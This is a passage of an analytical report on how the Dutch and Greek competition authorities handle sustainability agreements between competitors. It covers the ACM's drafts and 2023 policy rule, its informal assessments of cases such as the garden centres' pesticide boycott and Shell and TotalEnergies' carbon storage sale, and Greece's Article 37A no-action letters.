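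The ACM proposed not to require full compensation of users for certain environmental agreements, which departed from the Commission's reading of the fair share condition. To qualify, an agreement had to prevent or limit obvious environmental damage and efficiently help meet an international or national standard that bound the government. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch competition authority offers more leeway for environmental sustainability initiatives* (2020), the benefits of such an agreement to society as a whole only had to equal or exceed the disadvantages for users.

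The ACM thought it could be fair to leave users partly uncompensated because their demand for the product creates the problem that society has to solve. Users also enjoy the environmental benefits like everyone else.

The ACM gave the example of five manufacturers of a semi-finished product that agree to make their production carbon-neutral within five years. None of them is in the emissions trading scheme, so their cuts do not free up allowances for other firms to use. Prices rise by 7%, and the buyers of the end product make up 30% of the Dutch population. The ACM gave no totals, but suppose that the price increase costs buyers €100 million and the lower emissions are worth €150 million to Dutch society. The buyers' share of the benefit is €45 million, so the agreement fails if it has to compensate them fully. It passes under the draft because the whole €150 million counts.

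This is close to the Austrian test, but the Dutch authority proposed to reach it by interpreting the existing statute, without new legislation. The draft also confined the test more tightly, because agreements on animal welfare, working conditions and public health still had to provide full compensation. In another of the draft's examples, an agreement to sell only pork from pigs with better living conditions would raise prices by 10% at first and by just under 5% after ten years. The agreement fails because consumers would be willing to pay only 3% more for the improvement.

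The ACM received 27 responses to the draft, the vast majority of them positive, according to its *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines* (2021). In January 2021 the ACM published a second version, *Sustainability agreements* (2021). An agreement could now also qualify by helping to achieve a "concrete policy goal", such as a government target to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a certain percentage by a certain year.

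Requiring a standard or a public goal partly answers the objection that companies should not charge customers for causes the companies chose themselves, since a government has chosen the cause. The requirement also restricts companies that want to do more than the government asks, because the ACM would again require full compensation if an agreement was more ambitious than the standard or goal.

The drafts also partly explained what "efficiently" means. Where a policy goal exists, economists can value a tonne of avoided emissions at the cost of the other measures needed to reach the goal. If those measures cost €100 a tonne, an agreement that costs users €80 a tonne is an efficient way to reach the goal, and one that costs them €120 is not.

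For plans that competition law did not allow, the ACM pointed to a bill then before parliament that would let companies ask the minister to make their initiative binding on the whole sector. A public rule would then replace the private agreement. The ACM warned that parliament might not pass the bill, and its final rule of 2023 does not mention the bill.

### From interpreting the law to setting priorities

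The ACM did not finalise the second draft. Many of the agreements companies brought to it affected trade between member states, so Article 101 applied, and the ACM wanted to wait for the European discussion. In June 2023 the Commission adopted its Horizontal Guidelines on agreements between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability. They give less room for out-of-market benefits than the Dutch drafts did.

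The ACM (2023) then replaced its draft with a much shorter policy rule on its oversight of sustainability agreements, the *Beleidsregel Toezicht ACM op duurzaamheidsafspraken*. It announced the rule on 4 October 2023, and the rule took effect two days later. At the same time, the responsible junior minister (Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2023) withdrew the government's own 2016 policy rule on competition and sustainability.

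The ACM's policy rule serves a different purpose from the guidelines it had drafted. In its announcement, *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* (2023), the ACM explained that it uses guidelines to interpret a law and policy rules to explain how it will exercise its powers. In the drafts, it had argued that the five manufacturers' agreement met the conditions for an exemption. If the courts agreed, the agreement would be lawful, the manufacturers could enforce it against each other, and their customers could not claim damages for it. The ACM has dropped that argument and now follows the Commission's interpretation of the law. It promises only that it will not pursue certain agreements.

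The shorter text also leaves out much of the drafts' practical help, including the worked examples and a provision that let companies with a combined market share of up to 30% describe the benefits of their agreement without quantifying them.

Kuipers, Beetstra and van Roosmalen (2023), in *Sustainability and Competition*, credited the ACM with putting sustainability at the top of the competition community's agenda, but thought the final arrangement "could be somewhat disappointing".

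The ACM is less generous than it used to be, but it still promises "in principle" not to investigate two kinds of agreement: those that make companies comply with a binding rule and those that prevent environmental damage. It says that, as an independent regulator, it has some freedom to decide which possible infringements to investigate. The Austrian government took a narrower view of that freedom.

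### Agreements to obey a neglected rule

The compliance route is based on paragraph 528 of the Horizontal Guidelines, which concerns international treaties, agreements and conventions. Some countries sign a ban on child labour or on logging certain tropical trees but do not fully implement or enforce it. If companies agree only to comply with such a ban, the Commission considers their agreement to be outside Article 101, so it needs no exemption and the companies do not have to calculate anyone's benefits. The ACM reads the Dutch cartel ban the same way.

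The ACM then extends the idea to rules in national and EU law. It does not say that an agreement to comply with those rules is outside the cartel ban, only that it will in principle not investigate such an agreement further. The conditions are otherwise the same:

- The agreement's only aim is compliance with the rule.
- The requirement or prohibition is sufficiently precise.
- The rule is legally binding.
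- The authorities have not fully implemented or enforced it.

Suppose Dutch law forbids shipyards to blast old paint off hulls in the open air, but inspectors rarely visit. The yards agree to pay for a joint inspector and to report anyone who breaks the ban. This agreement should qualify. It would not qualify if the law only told yards to take reasonable care of the environment, because that duty is too vague, or if the ban appeared only in a voluntary code. It would also not qualify if public inspectors already enforced the ban everywhere, because the agreement would be unnecessary, or if the yards also agreed on a surcharge for indoor blasting, because compliance would no longer be their only aim.

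The ACM worked through a similar case in its 2021 draft. Wood processors with 90% of the Dutch market agree to buy only wood that growers have produced in line with local law. The ACM accepted a shared list of approved regions, a common label, and a fund to check compliance, into which each company pays 1.5% of its turnover. It rejected a plan to publish the names of each company's suppliers, since this could reveal sensitive information to competitors. The companies could send the names to a central organisation instead. It also rejected a fixed surcharge, because each company could decide for itself whether to pass on its costs.

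In the 2023 rule, the ACM defends the extension to national and EU law by arguing that the authority should not protect "oneigenlijke concurrentie", which its English version translates as "illicit competition". This is competition that would not have existed if everyone had obeyed the binding rule. For example, a yard that blasts hulls outdoors can undercut a yard that obeys the law and take its customers. An agreement that ends this advantage restricts only competition that the legislature had already forbidden. The ACM applies this reasoning whether the binding rule comes from a treaty, the EU or the Dutch parliament.

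This is a strong argument, and it explains why the compliance route has no fair share test. Customers have no good claim to a discount that depends on breaking the law. But the argument equally supports treating such an agreement as lawful, and on that question the ACM has become more cautious. In its 2020 draft, the ACM said that the cartel ban did not cover agreements to respect the laws of the countries where companies do business. Companies that agree to obey a national law now get only the promise not to investigate, unless a treaty contains the same rule.

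The compliance route extends beyond the environment because the ACM defines sustainability to include human rights, living incomes, healthy food and animal welfare. The Chicken of Tomorrow would still not have qualified, because its standards exceeded the legal minimum.

### Agreements to prevent environmental damage

The other route covers environmental-damage agreements, and here the ACM does weigh benefits against costs. It defines environmental damage as damage to the environment from producing, transporting or consuming goods and services. Greenhouse gas emissions and wasted raw materials are examples. The ACM will not investigate further if a preliminary inquiry indicates that the agreement meets several conditions.

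The agreement must first contribute efficiently to meeting an international or national standard, or achieving a concrete policy goal, on preventing such damage. The five manufacturers can point to the national target for carbon dioxide. Companies that agree to reduce a pollutant that no government has addressed cannot use this route, however harmful it is.

It must also be plausible that the agreement is necessary to obtain the environmental benefits. The manufacturers could argue that if only one of them invests in carbon-neutral production, it will lose customers to the other four. The final rule gives little guidance on what makes such an argument plausible. In the 2021 draft, the ACM had asked for reasons why no less restrictive measure would work and why each restriction was essential. It had also ruled out agreements that cost users more than a forthcoming government measure with a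 similar aim.

The benefits must then sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition. The €150 million benefit in the manufacturers' case exceeds the €100 million cost, although the ACM does not say what margin is sufficient. The coal deal would still fail this condition if the ACM repeated its 2013 calculation.

The consumer condition is the vaguest of them. Buyers of the affected products have to get some of the benefits, and their part has to be "appreciable and objective". At the very least, they must belong to the group that benefits. The ACM does not say in the rule whether the part must be large enough to make up for what they lose. Conventus Law reads the route as covering agreements that do not fully compensate consumers, and this is the most natural reading, since the route would otherwise add little to the ordinary exemption. The manufacturers' example shows how the tests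 differ:

| Test | What has to outweigh the €100 million cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | the buyers' own €45 million | no exemption |
| The ACM's drafts | society's €150 million | exempt, in the ACM's view |
| The 2023 rule | society's €150 million, if the buyers' €45 million is an appreciable part | no further investigation, but no exemption either |

What counts as an appreciable benefit is less clear when the benefit spreads across the world. The ACM notes that everyone on earth benefits from lower carbon dioxide emissions. If a €150 million climate benefit were divided equally among 8 billion people, each of 5 million Dutch buyers would receive about 2 cents. The method in the ACM's drafts avoids this problem by valuing the benefit as the cost of other Dutch measures that are no longer necessary, a saving that stays in the Netherlands. But the final rule does not specify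 which method companies should use.

Some competition must also remain, though the rule does not specify how much. In the 2021 draft, the ACM accepted that even an agreement across a whole market might leave enough competition if companies still competed on other important points. The five manufacturers could therefore probably all take part if they continued to set their own prices.

When the ACM applies these conditions, it considers the polluter-pays principle, which favours leaving buyers partly uncompensated. It also considers the need for all authorities in the European competition network to enforce Article 101 effectively, which gives it a reason not to depart too far from the others. Lexgo's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation* concluded that the rule closes the gap with the Horizontal Guidelines but leaves room for different assessments of fair share.

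An ordinary cartel can't use either route by claiming an environmental purpose. If companies show that they are pursuing a sustainability goal, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether their agreement is a restriction by object, the ACM will examine the agreement's effects. It won't do so if the goal disguises price fixing, a division of markets or customers, or a limit on production or innovation. AI developers that planned a joint pause would have to explain why their agreement did not limit innovation.

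### Asking the authority first

Companies that are unsure about an agreement can ask the ACM for informal guidance. A single company, a trade association or a representative can make the request, and they can discuss it with the ACM beforehand. The ACM prefers to hear from them early, as long as the plan is concrete enough to assess. A request must include:

- the companies involved
- a contact person
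- a description of the planned agreement
- an explanation of why it is a sustainability agreement and, if relevant, an environmental-damage agreement
- the specific question for the ACM
- the companies' own legal assessment, as far as they can provide one
- any other relevant information or documents
- any contact with another authority about the agreement, and any court case
- any confidential business information

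The ACM expects less of legal assessments from small companies with few resources. In principle it relies on the information it receives and does no research of its own, although it can use public sources, ask the companies for more information or question third parties. Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the ACM keeps the information they provided.

The ACM has no fixed deadline for responding. It promises to respond within a reasonable time and says the process often takes several months, depending on how complicated the plan is and how quickly the companies answer questions. That may be acceptable for a recycling scheme that will run for years, but developers that want to respond together to a newly discovered danger in their models would need an answer much sooner.

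The ACM can answer orally, by email or by letter. Its answer briefly describes the facts and gives the main legal and economic reasons for its view. For an agreement that fits one of the two routes, the answer may simply be a provisional conclusion that the ACM will not investigate further. The ACM intends to publish all its informal assessments, after agreeing with the companies involved on a version without confidential details, so that other companies can learn from them. Its website lists assessments as recent as July 2026 (ACM, 2023).

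Companies that have asked also receive protection from fines. Suppose the ACM tells the five manufacturers that their agreement does not appear to break the law, or that it will not investigate further, but later finds that the agreement did not meet the conditions. The ACM will in principle not fine them if they informed it in good faith, it made no explicit reservation in its assessment, and they promptly change the agreement.

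Companies can get the same protection without asking, provided they have made their agreement public, can show that they followed the policy rule in good faith, and promptly correct the agreement if it turns out to be unlawful. This saves them months of waiting, but they have to interpret terms such as "appreciable" themselves and disclose the agreement to their customers, who might sue them.

Protection from fines does not guarantee that an agreement can continue, because the ACM can still intervene and require changes. By then the manufacturers might have spent heavily on new equipment, and the companies that invested first would have the most to lose.

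### The risks that remain

The policy rule does not change the law or how courts interpret it. If one of the manufacturers' customers sues for damages, the court will apply Article 101 itself, even if the ACM has chosen not to investigate, and €45 million in benefits does not fully compensate buyers for a €100 million cost.

An informal assessment gives companies little more to rely on. The ACM describes it as a provisional view of the facts the companies presented. It is not a formal decision and creates no rights or obligations for anyone.

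The ACM also makes no promises on behalf of the Commission or the competition authorities of other member states. If the manufacturers sell their product in Germany as well, the German authority can reach its own conclusion.

The agreement may also be void. If carbon-neutral production costs more than expected, one of the five manufacturers could return to its old process, and the ACM's promise not to investigate would not help the other four stop it.

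## What Dutch companies asked the authority, and what followed

From 2022 to July 2026, the ACM announced that it had no objection to at least 17 sustainability agreements. It judged the first five under its draft guidelines and the other twelve under the policy rule. One of the first five, a plan by garden centres to boycott growers who use illegal pesticides, looked like a serious breach of cartel law. It is also the only agreement whose effects the ACM has publicly examined afterwards.

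### A boycott of plant growers

Some growers of ornamental plants use illegal pesticides. Their plants may grow better, or fewer may die, which gives these growers an advantage over those who obey the law. Neither inspections by the Dutch food and product safety authority, the NVWA, nor private certification labels ended the practice.

In 2022 the trade association Tuinbranche Nederland asked the ACM to assess an agreement between some of its members. They included the chains Intratuin, Praxis and Hornbach and a purchasing organisation for 200 garden centres, and they had about 70% of the retail market for ornamental flowers and plants. Accredited laboratories test plants at random for them, as the ACM explained when it announced its decision. What happens next depends on the result, according to the ACM's *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector* (2025):

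- If a laboratory finds an illegal pesticide, the retailer that bought the plants stops buying from the grower. It makes an exception if the grower did not use the substance, for example because the wind carried it from elsewhere.
- If tests find illegal substances on the same grower's plants again, all the participants ban that grower's plants and report the suspected violation to the NVWA.
- The grower can return after explaining what it has done to stop using illegal pesticides. The retailers then have its plants tested again.

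A grower caught repeatedly therefore loses access to about 70% of the Dutch retail market at once. Martijn Snoep, then the ACM's chairman, acknowledged that agreements between competitors to exclude suppliers are "usually at odds with the competition rules".

In its *Letter in response to sustainability initiative about reduction of illegal pesticides*, the ACM accepted the garden centres' agreement because it did not think competition law should protect competition based on illegal products or production methods. Competitors may agree to curtail illegal methods if they go no further than that, if the arrangement is open and transparent, and if they take great care before excluding anyone. The garden centres also exchanged no competitively sensitive information. The ACM concluded that the agreement was not anticompetitive, so it did not need to weigh benefits against costs.

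It also did not examine whether any restriction in the agreement might be a necessary part of a legitimate arrangement, or whether the agreement might meet the four conditions for an exemption. If a banned grower sued and the court found a restriction, the garden centres would have to make both of these fallback arguments without the ACM's help.

A grower could challenge the agreement by citing a 2013 case about Slovak banks, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that public authorities, not private companies, are responsible for ensuring compliance with the law. Three lawyers at De Brauw raise this objection in their chapter of the International Antitrust Law Committee's *Sustainability and Antitrust* (2025). They also report the counterargument that the Court was concerned with laws that require complex assessments, which would leave room for agreements to enforce precise rules. A laboratory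 can establish whether a plant carries a banned substance, but it is harder to establish whether the grower sprayed it or the wind brought it, and under the agreement the grower's customers make that judgement.

### Six confrontations and no ban

For its impact assessment, published in February 2025, the ACM interviewed Tuinbranche Nederland, the environmental organisation Natuur & Milieu and the NVWA. It also compared existing studies of pesticides on plants.

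The ACM found that garden centres or the trade association had confronted growers about suspected illegal pesticides six times. No test had caught the same grower again, so the retailers had never imposed the collective ban, the part of the agreement that most needed the ACM's approval. A first warning may be enough to change a grower's behaviour, or the laboratories may retest growers too rarely to catch a second offence. The ACM did not report how often the laboratories retested growers, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

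The evidence on illegal pesticide use is conflicting. Measurements taken from 2021 to 2024 on plants sold by the participants show a decline in illegal substances. The NVWA's own inspections, for which the ACM had results up to 2023, showed no improvement. The two sets of data were collected with different methods, and the ACM said it could not definitively determine whether the agreement had reduced illegal use.

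Even the decline in the participants' figures is hard to attribute to the agreement, because the sharpest drop seems to have started around 2022, just before the sanctions officially took effect. Growers may have changed their practices in anticipation, or something else may have caused the decline. In 2023 and 2024 the laboratories found illegal substances above the study's threshold only on plants from foreign growers. The trade association suggested that foreign growers might know less about the sanctions or the law. The laboratory results would fit an agreement that works on Dutch growers, but there was no comparison with similar growers who sell to other shops.

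The ACM also said there were no indications of higher plant prices, but it had not analysed price trends statistically or checked for a waterbed effect, in which growers sell the treated plants to garden centres outside the agreement or abroad. A similar effect had weighed heavily against the coal deal.

The ACM nevertheless concluded that the agreement had a positive effect on competition, since retailers were using it and it prevented illicit competition. This conclusion is too strong, because the agreement prevents illicit competition only if it reduces illegal pesticide use, which the ACM had just said it could not establish.

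All three organisations that the ACM interviewed supported the agreement. The NVWA's support is the most persuasive, because its own inspections gave it no reason to favour the garden centres. Natuur & Milieu, by contrast, was involved in the initiative. The ACM interviewed no growers, although they would suffer most from a mistaken ban. Its study does show that competitors carried out the agreement for two years without obvious abuse, and that some took sustainability measures that went beyond it.

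### A common carbon price

In 2021 the regional operators of the Dutch electricity and gas networks wanted to use the same price for carbon dioxide when deciding what to buy and build. The price would make polluting equipment look more expensive in their calculations, but nobody would pay it. They planned to start at €50 a tonne and had raised the figure to €100 by the time the ACM announced its opinion in February 2022.

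For example, suppose an operator can buy a standard transformer or one that costs €2,500 more and avoids 30 tonnes of emissions over its life. If the operator values emissions at €50 a tonne, the avoided emissions are worth €1,500, so it buys the standard transformer. At €100 a tonne, they are worth €3,000, so it buys the cleaner one, and network users pay the extra €2,500 through their tariffs.

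Each operator serves its own region, so it was not obvious that they competed at all. But the regulator compares their costs, and an operator with lower costs than the others does better. *Dutch regulator actively facilitating sustainability developments* (Beetstra, van de Vijver and Willis, 2022) explains that an agreement on part of those costs could weaken this comparison, which serves as a substitute for competition.

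The ACM found that €50 a tonne would have no appreciable effect on costs and tariffs. A higher price might, so the ACM also considered an exemption and treated the plan as an environmental-damage agreement. As in its drafts, it capped the operators' price at the cost of the government's most efficient measures. In the example, the cleaner transformer avoids emissions at about €83 a tonne, so it is worth buying if the government's measures cost €100 a tonne.

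The ACM accepted that the operators needed to act together, since one that bought cleaner equipment alone would look less efficient than the others. They would still compete to find the cheapest equipment after including the carbon price. The ACM required them to check every year that their carbon price did not exceed the official estimates. According to Beetstra and colleagues, the ACM classified the plan as an environmental-damage agreement in a single sentence, without giving reasons, although this classification determined which fair share test applied.

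### Two oil companies set a price together

Shell and TotalEnergies asked the authority about a plan to store other companies' carbon dioxide in their empty gas fields under the North Sea. The plan was part of Aramis, a project that would build a shared pipeline. To get the project started, the two companies planned to sell the first 5 million tonnes of annual capacity together and agree on the price.

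The ACM estimated that this was 20.4% of the market (Hirst, 2022, *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability*). The contracts would run for 15 years. The two companies would sell the rest of their capacity separately and in competition with other owners of empty gas fields.

Competitors who set prices together rarely get an exemption, but the ACM thought this plan met all four conditions. The companies would avoid duplicating infrastructure, reduce their risk and create a new market. Their customers would be better off, the project needed the joint sale to get started, and competition would remain for about 80% of the capacity. The ACM said in *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2* (2022) that the plan was lawful under both Dutch and European rules.

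The ACM added that even if customers had been worse off, the plan would probably have qualified as an environmental-damage agreement because of its benefits to society. It did not need this argument, and Hirst thought the European Commission could probably have approved the plan on the ordinary grounds alone.

The joint sale went ahead. More than 20 potential customers came forward, and their demand exceeded the 5 million tonnes on offer, so the companies had to devise a procedure for choosing among them, according to Aramis (2023). The ACM had removed a legal obstacle to the project, but the financial risk remained. In 2025 Shell and TotalEnergies decided not to invest in the pipeline itself, and the Dutch government committed €639 million to keep the project going, according to OE Digital's *Netherlands Commits $726M for Aramis CCS as Shell, TotalEnergies Opt Out*.

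### Later approvals

The ACM published its first opinion under the policy rule on 4 October 2023, the day it announced the rule. Dutch waste collectors wanted to offer new business customers only contracts that required the customers to separate their waste into at least two streams. The law already required this of nearly all these customers, but the authorities did not fully enforce it.

The ACM applied its binding-rule route, the part of the policy rule that covers compliance with neglected laws. The collectors asked for no more than the law required. They took part voluntarily, could choose which types of waste to separate, and could make exceptions. A few customers produced too little waste for the legal duty to apply, and for them the agreement might restrict competition, but the ACM considered this group too small to matter.

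Most later requests involved less risk to competition. In August 2024 the ACM approved a plan by Dutch banks to interpret their sustainability reporting duties in the same way. An EU directive required large companies to report on their environmental and social impact, but banks interpreted it differently from one another, so nobody could compare their reports. The banks wanted to use a digital platform to agree on calculation methods and data sources, starting with their business in transport, agriculture and property. The ACM saw no appreciable restriction of competition because any bank could join, participation was voluntary, and the banks would not share competitively sensitive information.

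In December 2024, the ACM assessed a plan by asphalt producers that could affect prices more directly. The producers wanted to phase out production at high temperatures, which uses more energy. The ACM applied the Commission's conditions for sustainability standards. All producers could join on equal terms, outsiders had no obligations, and participants could adopt stricter standards and would share no sensitive information. The ACM could not rule out a small price increase but thought a significant one unlikely.

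The asphalt plan only required producers to change how they made their product. Unlike the coal deal, it took no capacity off the market.

In July 2026 the ACM approved a plan by the maritime organisation Nederland Maritiem Land to develop common data formats and rules for access, although the details had not yet been worked out. The Dutch government is funding a programme to build about 30 cleaner ships, and the shipbuilders, suppliers and shipping companies need to exchange technical data. They now email each other drawings and convert them by hand, and a recorded length of 100 may mean centimetres or metres.

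According to the ACM's *Informal guidance regarding the Digital Collaboration program* (2026), each company would keep its data in its own system and decide who could see it. It could restrict a file to named partners, show everyone the basic specifications only, or make the whole file public. The ACM found it plausible that the organisation could set this up without appreciably restricting competition, but it listed points to watch:

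- The process for agreeing on the rules should be transparent, including while the work is still under way.
- Everyone affected should be able to take part on fair and non-discriminatory terms.
- Participants should be able to switch software suppliers.
- The organisation should make sure that participants understand its competition protocol, and the system should have safeguards such as access logs.

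The ACM was particularly concerned about files open to everyone. Making a file public, unlike emailing a drawing, doesn't require choosing recipients, so the person sharing it may not think about which competitors will read it.

The shipbuilding programme also aims to make the Netherlands and Europe more secure and less dependent on others. The ACM did not assess it on that basis, but said it was now open to giving informal guidance on cooperation for "resilience" as well as sustainability. Dutch companies may therefore start asking the ACM about security cooperation too, without any change in the statute.

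Later that month the ACM approved a pricing experiment. Thuiswinkel.org, a trade association for online shops, wanted to test whether customers send back fewer clothes if they have to pay for returns. Dutch customers return about 25% of the clothes they buy online, and shops cannot resell 1 to 3% of returned clothing. But if several competitors started charging for returns at the same time, it could look like a price cartel.

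The study's design, set out in the ACM's *Informele beoordeling onderzoek retourkosten webwinkels* (2026), keeps the shops from coordinating. Three to five shops will take part, probably with a combined share of no more than 20% of online clothing sales. Each sets its own fee and decides with the association when to introduce it. The shops do not know who else is taking part, and an independent research agency collects the data and publishes only combined results. The ACM also reminded Thuiswinkel.org that a trade association may not, in principle, advise its members on prices. If Thuiswinkel.org later wants a broader agreement, it will need results robust enough to show that the agreement is necessary.

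### How many needed special treatment?

The 17 known approvals can be grouped by legal ground:

| Ground | Approvals in 2022 | Approvals since October 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appreciable restriction | plastic handles, wind power | web-shop standard, coffee capsules, banks, asphalt, clothing, thrift stores, ship data, return fees | 10 |
| Ordinary exemption | carbon storage | none | 1 |
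| Binding-rule route | garden centres | commercial waste | 2 |
| Environmental-damage route | carbon price | none | 1 |
| Not classified | none | natural stone, metals, brick pallets | 3 |

The garden centres' agreement could also go in the first row, because the ACM found that it was not anticompetitive. It is in the third because the ACM reached that finding using the argument about illicit competition that it later used to justify the binding-rule route. The unclassified approvals are the TruStone natural-stone initiative, a deposit scheme for brick pallets, and an agreement on responsible business conduct in the metals industry. *Dutch competition authority issues positive guidance on sustainability collaboration* (Ersbøll) covers the metals agreement.

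Ten of the 14 classified agreements needed no exemption or leniency, and the carbon storage plan qualified under the ordinary rules. Of the other three, the grid operators' carbon price agreement would probably have passed the ordinary test too, since nearly everyone in the Netherlands uses energy and the people who paid for the cleaner equipment would also benefit from it. De Brauw's *Dutch competition authority willing to walk the talk on sustainability agreements* (2022) concluded that the Commission would have reached the same result as the ACM in both the carbon price and the carbon storage cases.

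The special treatment therefore probably mattered most to the garden centres and the waste collectors, who both wanted to make others obey existing law. The Commission is stricter and considers such agreements unnecessary where EU or national law already obliges each company to comply. De Brauw's lawyers said in their chapter for the International Antitrust Law Committee that the ACM's opinions under the policy rule generally do not test the limits of EU law, and named the waste agreement as the most likely exception.

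The authority is not known to have decided any case since 2023 on the environmental-damage route, the more controversial part of the policy rule. Three of the twelve approvals since then are unclassified, so the route could account for at most a quarter of them.

So companies rarely needed the ACM's leniency, at least for the agreements that became public. Most received reassurance, in the form of a reasoned opinion and protection from fines. Some had little reason to worry. Coca-Cola asked the ACM about a plan by soft-drink suppliers to remove the plastic handles from multipacks, even though the suppliers' own market study had already found that the handles did not matter to competition. In 2026 a trade association for thrift stores asked whether it could negotiate liability clauses and notice periods for its 65 members. The ACM's *Informal guidance for BKN* (2026) confirmed that these terms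 did not affect how the stores competed.

These requests are evidence that companies worry about cartel law even when their plans are harmless. It is harder to show that the ACM's answers changed what the companies did. Hirst described the opinion on carbon storage as critical to the venture, but the soft-drink suppliers might have removed their handles anyway. A trade association may also want an opinion mainly to persuade hesitant members.

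Companies can wait more than a year for the ACM's reassurance. The ACM answered the thrift stores about two months after they wrote, and gave Thuiswinkel.org its opinion on return fees in less than three months. But its assessment of an agreement on human rights and environmental standards in the clothing industry came 16 months after the first request in November 2023, according to the ACM's *Informele beoordeling Verbond voor Duurzame Kleding, Textiel en Schoenen* (2025).

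The count may also understate how often companies wanted the special treatment, because the public record since 2022 contains approvals and no refusals. The ACM's leaflet on the procedure, *Samen duurzaam ondernemen*, explains that if the authority sees risks to competition, it discusses with the companies how to remove them. An agreement that began with a serious restriction could therefore lose it before the ACM wrote its opinion, and would then appear in the first row of the table. If companies withdraw a request, there may be no public record of it. Even some approvals are poorly documented, since the ACM published only news releases on the joint purchase of wind power and the web-shop standard.

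The ACM published its objections in the coal and chicken cases. A company with a similar plan today might learn in a first conversation that it had little chance, and drop the plan before there was anything to publish. The public record may therefore be missing such cases. The ACM could clear up much of this uncertainty by reporting how many requests it receives and how many end without an opinion.

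## Greece: a sandbox and no-action letters for public-interest agreements

Companies in Greece can ask the HCC for a no-action letter on almost any public-interest ground. The letter is the HCC's written promise not to act against them. A single company can also ask for one about its own conduct. Greek law has provided for these letters since January 2022, but none is publicly known.

### From a staff paper to Article 37A

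The project began in July 2020 with the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC)'s *Staff Discussion paper*, which suggested ways to consider sustainability under the EU rules on agreements and dominant companies. In February 2021 the HCC and the Dutch ACM published a joint technical study on the subject. They also led a working group of European competition authorities, which adopted nine proposals.

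In its 2021 note to the OECD, the HCC disagreed with the traditional reading of the fair share condition. It argued that "consumers" are an abstract category in competition law, so gains for some can make up for losses to others. The law already accepts this for brands. For example, a perfume maker may supply only elegant shops, which raises the price even for buyers who don't care about elegance, as long as the perfume becomes more valuable to buyers overall. The HCC also wanted to count the harm that today's buyers will suffer from climate change later in life, and the interests of people not yet born.

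The comparison with brands supports allowing some buyers to lose if other buyers gain more, but it doesn't justify counting benefits to people who never buy the product. Another difficulty, which the HCC itself admitted, is that the buyers who value sustainability least, and are therefore hardest to compensate, may be among the poorest.

In July 2021 the HCC opened a public consultation on a sandbox. It borrowed the term from financial regulation, where companies can test a new product under supervision "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

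The HCC published two of the responses, one from GSEVEE, a confederation of Greek professionals, craftsmen and merchants, and the other from the American Bar Association's Antitrust Law Section. The section's cover letter, *Hellenic Competition Commission’s Sustainability Sandbox Proposal* (2021), called the plan an "important initiative" and raised no objections, leaving the section's comments to an attached report. In its conclusions, the HCC thanked the respondents and listed its next steps, but did not summarise or answer any criticism. It later wrote on the scheme's online platform, *Sustainable Development Sandbox*, that it had gone ahead "in view of the positive comments received", again without describing any objections.

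The Hellenic Parliament passed Law 4886/2022 on 20 January 2022. The law added Article 37A, on no-action letters, to Law 3959/2011, the Greek competition act. As in Austria, the provision was a small part of a bill that implemented the EU directive on national competition authorities.

Article 37A leaves the detailed criteria to the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC), which set them out in *Απόφαση αριθμ. 789/2022* (Decision 789/2022), adopted in July 2022 after a second consultation. The decision is almost identical to the HCC's consultation draft, *Δημόσια Διαβούλευση για τα κριτήρια και προϋποθέσεις*, so any objections to the criteria had little effect. It still contains the sentence announcing that the HCC is putting the text out for consultation.

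The platform opened on 3 October 2022, a year later than planned. The HCC was the first national competition authority to introduce such a tool, according to *Building a sustainability strategy* (Ysewyn, 2023).

### What companies have to show

One or more companies active in Greece can apply, but only on their own behalf. The HCC rejects purely hypothetical requests, so the companies need at least a provisional timetable for carrying out their plan. It also will not consider a question identical to one in a case already before it or in a pending court case.

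Under Decision 789/2022, applicants must demonstrate three things:

- There is an overriding public-interest reason for the conduct.
- There is real legal uncertainty, because the conduct raises a new or difficult problem of competition law. The typical case is a question that neither the HCC, the Commission nor the courts have examined.
- The conduct is of major importance to the applicants and, more generally, to the national economy.

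The last requirement fits badly with the scheme's purpose. When the Hellenic Competition Commission presented the sandbox, it said the scheme was especially for small and medium-sized companies. It had told the OECD that Greece has about 821,000 of them and that they need to cooperate to afford greener production. But ten bakeries in Thessaloniki that want to share an efficient oven, for example, will struggle to show that it matters to the Greek economy.

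A request must raise a new or difficult problem, which excludes many ordinary ones. This requirement would probably have ruled out the Dutch thrift stores that asked about liability clauses and the soft-drink suppliers that wanted to remove plastic handles, since neither plan raised a difficult question.

In their application, companies must describe the agreement, their economic and strategic reasons for it, the results they expect and when they expect them. They must support this with evidence such as studies, economic analyses and internal documents, and sign a declaration that the information is true and complete. If anything material changes while the HCC is considering the application, they must report it without being asked.

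Companies that meet all the requirements still have no right to a letter. The HCC decides whether one is appropriate, considering the legal uncertainty, the state of competition in the market, the benefit to sustainable development, and whether the companies could reach their goal with less effect on competition.

### Any public interest, and single companies too

Austria's exemption covers only ecological benefits, and the Dutch policy rule covers sustainability. In Greece, companies can apply under Article 37A when a matter of public interest arises, "particularly" (*ιδιαίτερα*) in connection with sustainable development. The HCC restates the article this way in Decision 789/2022 and confirms there that sustainable development is only an example.

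The decision then gives a non-exhaustive list of many other aims. Court rulings are the source of some, including public security, public health, the protection of workers and consumers, the fight against fraud, and the preservation of historical and artistic heritage. The HCC adds others, such as secure supply chains in a crisis, energy self-sufficiency, regional development and social cohesion. AI developers could therefore at least apply without presenting their agreement as environmental.

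The HCC's criteria are stricter than the law in one respect. They require an "overriding" reason, whereas Article 37A, as the decision restates it, requires only a matter of public interest. Companies whose aim is on the list may therefore also have to show why it should prevail in their case.

Even an overriding reason does not make an agreement lawful. The letter must set out why the agreement is either outside the cartel ban or meets the four conditions for an exemption. An agreement like that of the Austrian laundries, which leaves customers worse off overall, would not qualify for a letter under Article 37A on the traditional reading of fair share. To help the laundries, the HCC would have to apply its own broader idea of the consumer or argue that an overriding public interest takes an agreement outside the ban altogether. The HCC said in its 2021 proposal that case law allowed the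 second argument, but it is disputed how far EU law permits a national authority to use it.

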